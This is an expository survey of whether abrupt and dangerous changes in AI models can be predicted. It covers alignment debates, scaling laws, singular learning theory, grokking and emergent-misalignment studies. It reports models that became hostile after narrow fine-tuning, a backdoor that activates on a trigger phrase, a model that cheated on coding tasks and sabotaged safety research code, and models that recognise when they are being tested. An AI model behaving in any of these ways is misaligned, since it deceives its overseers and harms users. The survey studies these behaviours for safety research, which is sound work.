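He supposes that p, the chance that a single attempt fails, is one third for people with the usual amount of optimism. The chance of two successes is then 4/9, or about 44 percent. After adding competition between companies, secrecy and poor understanding of the systems, he puts the chance of failure at roughly 80 or 90 percent if AI companies carry on as they are. The formula is sound, but the one third and the later adjustments are guesses. The attempts also may not be independent, since people who succeed once may have found a method that works again.

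### How much carries over from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's earlier list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures beforehand. In his view, Yudkowsky often slipped into assuming they couldn't. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study and could investigate in advance how an AI might pretend to be better behaved than it is. He also saw no reason for a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its ability grows.

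Christiano is more worried about institutions. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it. Boiler insurers had to pay for explosions, but an AI company might profit for years from a system with a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The first moon landing worked because engineers had practised in settings less dangerous but similar enough for the lessons to apply. Developers might also catch an AI system trying to take over and learn from the attempt. He acknowledges that pessimists doubt whether similar enough settings exist for AI.

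Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the "first critical try" framing in 2022, restated his view in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He agrees that there will be critical attempts and that each new level of capability carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe, but he expects work with weaker systems to lower that risk substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Another commenter similarly said that the disagreement is about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that the essay has no argument that could settle this.

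Yudkowsky argues that developers understand current models far less well than NASA understood space, and that nobody can run a harmless test of a lethal system. These are good reasons to expect a wide gap between the systems developers can test safely and lethal ones, but they do not show how much of a particular safety method would still work on the lethal ones.

Small steps are informative only if something measurable changes before the danger arrives, so the two sides need to settle whether this happens with AI. Fermi's method worked because his counter clicked faster as the pile approached criticality. By contrast, one comment gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not help, because the air would fail to ignite each time.

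In his earlier criticism, Marks suggested that AI would give such a signal, because models might try to deceive people before they were good at it and get caught. Yudkowsky fears that a system too weak to win will behave well and give no signal. Evaluation awareness makes his fear more plausible. But researchers know about it because models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested, which is the kind of early, clumsy sign Marks had in mind.

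Researchers could measure transfer, at least between systems that are safe enough to test. The following comparisons would help.

| Measurement | Result that would favour the optimists | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a new model's failure rates, published before its training | Errors stay small, even when the model is much more capable | Whether the next step resembles earlier ones |
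| A detector tuned on a flaw planted in weak models, then tried on stronger ones | It still finds the flaw | Whether natural flaws look like planted ones |
| One model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | Similar rates of harmful behaviour | What the model would do if it could win |
| Behaviour with evaluation awareness suppressed | Little change | Whether the suppression was complete |

Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they look. If a forecast for the next generation of models is typically wrong by a factor of two, a forecast for five generations ahead will be wrong by a factor of 32 if every error points the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the typical factor is about five. Developers who measure every generation before building the next only have to forecast one step, so the error stays at about two. This is a strong argument for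 small steps, provided that developers actually stop to measure. But measuring each generation offers no protection if the critical step is unlike the others.

### What an analogy can establish

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, object to Yudkowsky and Soares's method as well as their conclusion. They complain that the book relies on parables instead of evidence from trained networks. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence cannot be tested now. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them every day. A critic who annotated their essay replied that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Barnett and colleagues wrote before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems,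 but those incidents were not attempts to kill anyone.

They particularly dislike the book's comparison of training with evolution. Evolution can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight directly. They prefer to compare training with upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Their critic answered that people brought up to condemn sex outside marriage often have it anyway.

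Christiano proposes animal breeding as a better comparison than evolution. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the range of abilities that humans have now, though the method might fail far beyond that range. Yudkowsky and Soares cite birth control as evidence that humans have escaped evolution's "goal" of reproducing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* counters that most people still want children, often specifically their own. Evolution, upbringing and breeding all resemble training in some ways but suggest quite different outcomes, so choosing between them requires knowing which similarities matter.

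Kraus has the same doubt about nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence could be harder to handle than a bomb. For example, bombs do not improve themselves. Kraus's reply, which is itself an analogy, is that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, while superintelligence has so far descended mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. That was a fair description in December 2025, but it has become much less accurate since AI agents began breaking into other people's computers.

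The historical cases are still useful, because a single case can refute a general claim. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because its makers can update it later has to explain how it differs from Viking 1. The Comet is a counterexample to the claim that a large margin in one test proves a design safe. Such cases show that a kind of failure is possible, even when the people involved are careful and well funded.

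Examples such as Mars Observer cannot show how likely a similar failure is for AI, partly because writers pick them for the lesson. A list that includes Mars Observer and omits the moon landing will make any project that gets only one attempt look hopeless. Counting all the cases would reduce this bias but still not give the odds for AI. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, about half of the cubesats (small satellites) launched up to around 2009 either never made contact or were lost within days. The share later fell to around 20 percent. Those odds are useful to someone about to launch a cubesat, but applying them to AI would require knowing why the satellites failed and whether trained networks fail for similar reasons.

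## Theories of training: what they predict about abrupt changes

Developers can forecast one property of a language model quite well before they train it: its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They train a series of small models, plot the loss against the amount of computation, and extend the curve. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that within one family of models the final loss depends in a regular way on just three numbers: the compute, the amount of data and the size of the network. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. For compute C, the simplest version is

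L(C) = L(C₀) · (C/C₀)^(−α)

Here C₀ is the compute of a reference model, and α is a constant that researchers fit to the small models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.05 in 2020. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations has a loss of 3.00. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the law predicts 2.67 at 10²¹ operations, 2.38 at 10²² and 2.12 at 10²³. Later versions of the law add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

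Like Fermi's predictions for his pile, the forecast uses measurable quantities and comes before the event. But Fermi got the shape of his curve from theory and needed measurements only for the numbers, while AI developers get both from experiment. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet predict α reliably in realistic settings, and nobody knows why the loss follows a power law.

The forecast is also an average over all tokens, so it is a poor guide to any particular ability. Suppose a model needs some skill for one token in 100,000. If it masters the skill and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by 0.00005, too little to notice. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) similarly argues that the average weights every token equally, although some are much more informative about an ability than others. It also finds that models trained with the same compute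 but on different data perform differently on the same tasks.

Eric Michaud and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, starting with the ones needed most often in its data. A smooth average could then consist entirely of jumps, because thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

Researchers have tried to predict abilities from the loss by fitting a second trend, between loss and performance on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the existing data and found that performance closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

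### Whether sudden abilities are real

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it, a definition that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. One of their examples was modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that smaller models seemed unable to do it, but accuracy began to climb suddenly after about 10²² training operations.

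Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the scoring method can create the jump. For example, a grader might give credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, would then score p¹⁰ on average.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
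| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother scores, many of the reported jumps disappeared.

Many harmful acts are also all-or-nothing, so gradual improvement in the underlying skills can still cause an abrupt rise in harm. An AI agent that needs 20 steps to break into a computer network, each of which must work, succeeds 1 percent of the time if it gets each step right with probability 0.8, and 36 percent of the time at 0.95. But gradual improvement makes the jump easier to forecast. Someone who measured the success rate of single steps in smaller models could calculate roughly where the jump would come, provided they knew which harmful act to study and how to break it into steps.

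Researchers once disputed whether sudden abilities exist, and now dispute which ones are genuine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during a single training run. Nobody has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network.

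Researchers have made some progress in forecasting the jumps themselves. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, makes an ability appear in less capable models than usual. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times the compute. A developer can use such a forecast to prepare for an ability, but its range is short, since a new model may use ten times the compute of the last.

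### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that scaling laws are part of a larger theory, still incomplete, which they call learning mechanics. They hope it will describe how training moves a network through its possible weights in the way that mechanics describes how forces move objects. They argue that the main obstacle is complexity, because developers can already record every weight and know every equation that changes one. They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is forming:

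- **Solvable cases.** Mathematicians can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn.
- **Useful limits.** Networks become easier to analyse as their layers grow infinitely wide, just as a gas is easier to describe than a handful of molecules. This analysis revealed a "lazy" regime, in which a network's internal representations barely change during training, and a "rich" one, in which it learns new ones. The scale of the network's initial output largely decides which regime it enters.
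- **Simple empirical laws.** Scaling laws are the best-known example.
- **Settings that researchers can disentangle.** Developers have to choose numbers such as the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. Theorists worked out how to rescale it with the network's width, so that developers can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.
- **Universal behaviour.** Networks with different designs, and even networks trained on different kinds of data, often develop similar internal representations, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

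The solvable cases include a genuine prediction of abrupt change. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by one matrix of weights after another. Under special starting conditions, such a network learns each pattern in its data separately. If a pattern has strength s, and a is how much of it a two-layer network has learned so far, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

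in suitable units of time. When a is very small, it grows in proportion to itself, like the neutrons in a pile, so nothing visible happens for a long while. Suppose a starts at one millionth. A pattern of strength 2 is half learned at time 3.6, and one of strength 1 at time 6.9. For the weaker pattern, the network needs 5.8 units of time to learn the first tenth and only another 2.2 to get from 10 to 90 percent. Anyone who had measured the data and the starting weights could say in advance when each jump would come. No such network could write a sentence, however, because language requires the nonlinear steps that this model leaves out.

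Another calculation gives a threshold for the training process itself. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. When h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200. When researchers train ordinary networks on the whole dataset at every step, the curvature climbs to about 2/η, then hovers there while training continues. The calculation gets the threshold right but not what happens there, because real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls and the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions. Theorists have since worked out an account of this behaviour that closely matches experiments.

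Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it should start from the equations of training. "Comprehensive" means that it should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, without trying to describe every detail. A humble theory would state clearly where it stops working, which nobody did for the reactors at Chernobyl. Simon and colleagues list a rigorous basis for AI safety work among the theory's uses.

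### Averages and rare dangers

Work on learning mechanics favours predicting the average case accurately over proving bounds on the worst case. This is a sensible choice for a young science. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that guarantees about neural networks are often too loose to be informative. For example, a proof that a model will make mistakes on fewer than 100 percent of its inputs would be correct but wouldn't show how accurate the model is.

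Average-case theories can also predict danger well. Fermi's k was an average over an enormous number of neutrons, and that average was enough because the danger came from their combined number. Some dangers from AI may be similar. If a model's skill at writing malicious software shows up across thousands of tasks, an average-case theory could in principle predict it.

A planted instruction or a jailbreak is different because it involves only a tiny share of inputs. If a model answers a billion requests a day and does something dangerous in response to one in ten million, it commits 100 dangerous acts a day, but its average behaviour is almost identical to that of a harmless model. Similarly, the stress at the corner where the Comet's cabin split was about 50% higher than the average its designers had calculated.

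A theory that predicted how much a model's behaviour varies, as well as its average, would be more useful than one that predicted only the average, and theories in physics often do predict such fluctuations. Even that would not be enough against people who deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, because the worst behaviour they can find matters more than how often it occurs in ordinary use.

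Simon and colleagues reply to several objections from people who think a theory of deep learning is impossible or pointless. Some say that researchers would have found one by now after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that far more people now study them and that most sciences took decades to develop. Others point out that theorists understand only very primitive networks. Simon and colleagues agree that understanding language models will take considerable time, but note that partial theories already help engineers choose learning rates and design training methods. They tell those who would prefer a theory of data that both are necessary. They also doubt that AI will solve the problem by itself before people do, and argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

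The most important objection here is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain a model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing their own theory, learning mechanics, to physics, the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of models' abilities, personalities and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. This is a fair description, but it means that even a successful theory of learning would need at least one more theory to connect it to dangerous behaviour. Similarly, engineers could not use thermodynamics, which they cite as a precedent, to predict when a boiler would burst. None of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade is about when a model will acquire a particular ability or become harmful.

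### How singular learning theory locates a change

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses abrupt changes more directly. It starts from the fact that many different weight settings can produce the same function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 would give the same results as 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5, because each pair multiplies the input by 6. A network whose weights can vary in this way without changing its function is called singular, and practically all neural networks are.

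Some solutions leave more freedom than others. To measure it, imagine collecting all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this collection shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction, each weight adds ½ to λ, so a solution with 100 weights has a λ of 50. A direction in which the loss does not change at all adds nothing, and one in which it rises with the fourth power adds only ¼. A solution with a low λ therefore depends on fewer precisely set weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the coefficient as a measure of how complex a model is.

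Watanabe's main result concerns a Bayesian learner, an idealised learner that considers all weight settings at once and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data. The probability it gives to the neighbourhood of a solution depends on a quantity called the free energy, F. After n examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's loss per example and the logarithm is the natural one. The probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner prefers the solution with the lowest free energy. The term nL penalises errors and λ log n penalises complexity. Because nL grows faster, the learner will accept more complexity for a better fit as it sees more data.

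Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 60.

| Examples, n | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,453 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 5,559 | 5,559 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,691 | Complex |

The favoured solution switches from the simple one to the complex one when 0.01n equals 50 log n, which happens near n = 54,500. The change is sharp, with the odds going from roughly 90 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to roughly 90 to 1 in favour of the complex one over about 1,000 examples centred on this point. The number of examples is the control parameter, and the theory gives its threshold.

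The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. If the difference in loss were 0.009 instead of 0.010, the solutions would change places near 61,200 examples. The formula also omits smaller terms, which could move the threshold by a thousand examples or more. A bigger problem for anyone who wants a warning is that the calculation needs the loss and the coefficient of the complex solution, which a developer cannot measure while the network is still at the simple one. Fermi's counter clicked faster with every layer, but nothing about the simple solution changes as the threshold approaches.

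Real training also differs from Bayesian learning because it follows a single path through the weights. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a workaround in which researchers treat training as if it were Bayesian, derive predictions about its stages, and check them on networks trained in the usual way.

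### What the coefficient has detected

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a practical way to estimate it. A program starts from the network's weights and changes them in small random steps, favouring settings with a low loss. If the average loss rises only a little, many nearby settings also have a low loss, and λ is low.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training two small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The larger was a language model with about 3 million weights. The researchers marked the end of a stage wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in the network at those points.

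| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned to predict each token from the one before |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some components began to look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | They found nothing significant |

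An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. After "A B C A B", it predicts C. Induction heads help a model pick up patterns from its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues gave good evidence that induction heads cause much of this ability in small models. They altered the network's design so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally take two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

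The other transformer, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large numbers. Its average loss did not show this decline, but the coefficient fell markedly. This may be the study's most interesting result for safety, because an average would miss a decline on rare inputs. However, in the theory's standard examples the coefficient rises at a transition, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of the falls an open problem. The estimate also showed only that something had changed, so they had to find out what by other means.

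George Wang and colleagues later estimated coefficients for individual components of a small transformer and found a previously unknown circuit for remembering common sequences of tokens. They did not have to specify in advance what kind of component to look for, which would be a great advantage in a search for unknown dangers. But the estimates take a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have tried the method only on toy models. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more, at least 100,000 times as many as the language model in the table.

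Researchers computed the coefficient at saved points in a training run and compared it with events they could identify afterwards, so they did not predict any of these changes. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Similar stages appear when researchers repeat a run from a different random start, so they could presumably forecast the stages of a rerun, but forecasting those of a new model is much harder.

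### Predictions made beforehand

The best advance prediction of an abrupt change comes from research on grokking. In these experiments, a small network trained on part of a modular addition table soon memorises the sums it sees, but it fails on the others for a long time before its accuracy on them suddenly rises. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained this as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises sums and one that applies the general rule. They trained the network with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising more sums requires larger weights, whereas the rule requires weights of the same size however many sums there are. Above some critical amount of data, the rule therefore requires smaller weights than memorising does.

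This explanation implied two effects that nobody had observed. A network that had learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continued with less than the critical amount of data. Near the critical amount, a network should end up only partly able to do new sums. Varma and colleagues tested and confirmed both predictions. Theirs is the only theory of abrupt changes in this section that has a control parameter, a threshold and a record of successful prediction for a nonlinear network. But language models train on far more varied data and see most of it only a few times, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown the quantitative results carry over to them.

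Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, made a more modest prediction. He trained transformers with about 142,000 weights on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the networks' activations came to represent these probabilities. The representation improved smoothly for roughly the first 30 million steps, but in one much longer run its error then began to rise. At about 50 million steps, Farrugia-Roberts proposed that the network was heading for a representation close to the ideal one and had passed the ideal on its way there. He predicted that the error would therefore level off, and it began to do so. But when he fitted a simple version of this model to the whole error curve, it did not match the measured values.

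### Changes inside a network and changes in its behaviour

In grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy follows gradual changes inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric method that a trained network used for modular addition, then measured how much of it was present at earlier points in training. The circuit that carries out this method had been growing gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed near chance. Accuracy jumped once the circuit was strong enough to determine the network's answers and training removed the memorised ones. Many gradual changes can also add up to an abrupt change in behaviour, as Singh and colleagues found in 2024 for components that behave like induction heads.

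Different components can also take over a task during training while the network's method and results stay the same. A developer who monitors only the internals will therefore get alarms about changes that do not matter, while monitoring only behaviour may reveal a change too late.

Internal signs sometimes appear before a model's behavior changes. In Hoogland's language model, the components that later formed induction heads began to work together two stages earlier, before the model's output showed any sign of the new ability. In another type of language model, internal structures for grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure because they had already studied the finished circuit, and most other work on early signs has the same limitation. To get a real warning, researchers would have to derive a measure from one model, use it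 to forecast the next, and publish the forecast before training finished.

The term "phase transition" can make these findings sound firmer than they are. Physicists use it for changes such as boiling, in which the density of water (the order parameter) jumps as the temperature (the control parameter) passes a critical value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) cites a warning from Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that the term is a metaphor when applied to deep learning, because training takes place far from equilibrium. The term is closer to literally true in some simplified models, such as a two-layer network for which Noa Rubin and colleagues derived a sudden switch between two competing states. Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift, whether or not the shift is discontinuous.

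The metaphor also leaves unclear which quantity is changing. Wei and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes, while induction heads appear during the training of a single model, and in singular learning theory the control parameter is the number of examples. Evidence of a jump as one of these quantities changes is not evidence of a jump as the others change. Graphs can also mislead because researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale. An ability that rises from chance to near perfection between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations looks abrupt on such a graph, but compute has grown a hundredfold, and a developer who trained several models in between could see the ability rise.

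An abrupt change also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, the ability to continue "A B C A B" can appear abruptly, but it is harmless. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful, would be a serious problem even if it developed gradually.

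## Attempts to calculate when a model's behaviour turns harmful

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested dangerous pastimes to a bored user. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

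The insecure code alone does not explain the model's hostility. The same kind of answers did not make the model hostile when the researchers changed the requests so that users wanted insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but hardly ever otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

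No theory had predicted emergent misalignment, and experts whom the researchers surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. But researchers can now reproduce the change at will and measure a model at every stage of it, so it is probably the best place to look for a danger threshold in a language model.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than comically wrong advice. Safety training made no clear difference, since a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

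Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, with no examples of bad behaviour, but still became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already contains something like it.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. Imitating a villain makes bad answers more likely, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens that imitation, and the rest of the villain's behaviour comes with it. Some of the o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which supports this explanation.

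Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offer a complementary reason. They trained a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave well, but only by penalising changes in its other answers. This narrow solution was less stable than the broad one and needed larger changes to the weights to fit the data equally well. This resembles grokking, in which a network switches from memorised sums to a general rule because the rule needs smaller weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for a narrow alternative by varying the learning schedule for one task, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned.

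The effect also occurs without data that researchers have deliberately spoiled. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks also became more deceptive, and that its misalignment scores rose sharply when it began to cheat during training. In one test it tried to sabotage safety research code about 12 percent of the time. The researchers had first given the model documents describing the cheats, so the experiment was still partly artificial. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

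### An abrupt turn during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes so many weights that it is hard to see what it has done. Turner and colleagues therefore built "model organisms", simplified cases for studying a problem, much as biologists use fruit flies. They produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In their best cases, about 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, while nearly all remained coherent.

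In the simplest case, the researchers froze the model and trained only a small addition to one layer. This addition could only push the activations along a single direction, by an amount that depended on the input. The direction was learned during training. It changed little for a while, then rotated towards its final position within a short stretch of training.

The rate of misaligned answers rose more gradually. But when the researchers amplified what fine-tuning had added in saved copies of the model, misalignment jumped at about the point where the direction turned. The internal change was therefore abrupt, but its effect at normal strength took longer to show. Amplifying the addition might be a useful test, because it can expose a tendency still too weak to appear in ordinary answers.

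Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied the same kind of transition through the model's behaviour. They needed an order parameter, a measured quantity that shows which regime a system is in. They wrote several in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values or how long-winded it is, and had another language model score the answers. They also measured statistically how much the model's distribution of answers changed between one point in training and the next. They could then calculate what percentage of the total change each order parameter accounted for.

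Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the weights at each step. The peak might therefore serve as a warning, and training software can record the norm with little extra computation. But the norm would presumably also peak when a model learns something harmless. Arnold and Lörch located the transition by comparing copies of the model saved before and after it, so they did not have to predict when it would happen.

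### A feature that rises before tests fail

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few features, drawn here from a list of 2.1 million. The researchers kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning and added each one to the original GPT-4o. Ten had a strong effect. The most powerful normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

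The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. However, they had used nine of the misaligned models to choose their features, which makes the result less impressive. A fair test would apply the feature to models that played no part in the choice.

In one experiment, researchers varied the share of bad examples in a training dataset of 6,000. For health advice, 25 percent was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code took 75 percent. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data, or 300 examples, was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

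The share of bad data acts as a control parameter, and the feature responds at a lower share than behaviour does, so in one sense it gives advance warning. But each share was tested in a separate training run, so the experiment does not show how much time a developer would have during a single run. The feature also rose at a 5 percent share for both kinds of data, although one kind needed a much larger share than the other to change behaviour. A developer could not have judged from the rise alone how far away the threshold was.

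The signal at 5 percent would be a false alarm if the developer responded by discarding the model, which had passed its test, but a useful warning if the developer went on to add more bad data. One reason to take the signal seriously is that the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more.

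This kind of misalignment is easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in the model trained on insecure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

### Predicting a shift from the training data

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's "persona vectors", which don't require a long list of features. A researcher describes in words a trait such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure then prompts the model sometimes to show the trait and sometimes to avoid it, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases. This difference is a direction in the activations that represents the trait.

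Chen and colleagues tested the method on two open models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on many datasets and compared how far the activations moved along a trait's vector with how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. But the vector for one trait also correlated with other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a warning of malice may reflect a different trait.

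The method can also be applied before fine-tuning, which brings it closer to a predictive theory. The researchers measured how far the answers in a dataset differed, along the vector, from the answers the model would have given by itself. Barez and colleagues report that this measurement identifies data that would induce the trait, both whole datasets and single examples. When applied to real conversations, it also revealed problems that were hard to see by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play that pushed a model towards sycophancy.

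A measure that correlates strongly with harm can rank datasets from safer to more dangerous, but the correlation does not give a threshold for raising an alarm. A developer has to choose one, and the number of false alarms then depends on how rare harmful datasets are. If 10 datasets in 1,000 are harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, the developer would get 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

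Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the test questions alone, before narrow fine-tuning, and found that these could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. Some of a model's weak points therefore seem to exist before it is trained on the bad data.

A developer could in principle combine these methods. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers set an acceptable range for a quantity beforehand, monitor that quantity during training, intervene when the model leaves the range, and retest the model. They add that no published system does all of this at scale.

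### A formula for when an answer tips

A model can also turn harmful in the middle of an answer, while its weights stay fixed. Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have derived a formula for when this happens. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) presents the first version, which analyses a single attention head, the component of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token counts when the network computes the next one.

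Their model contains three vectors, which in later versions they call A for the prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. It compares vectors using the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. At each step the head takes a weighted average of all the vectors so far, giving more weight to those that have a large dot product with the latest one. The model then outputs B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with this average.

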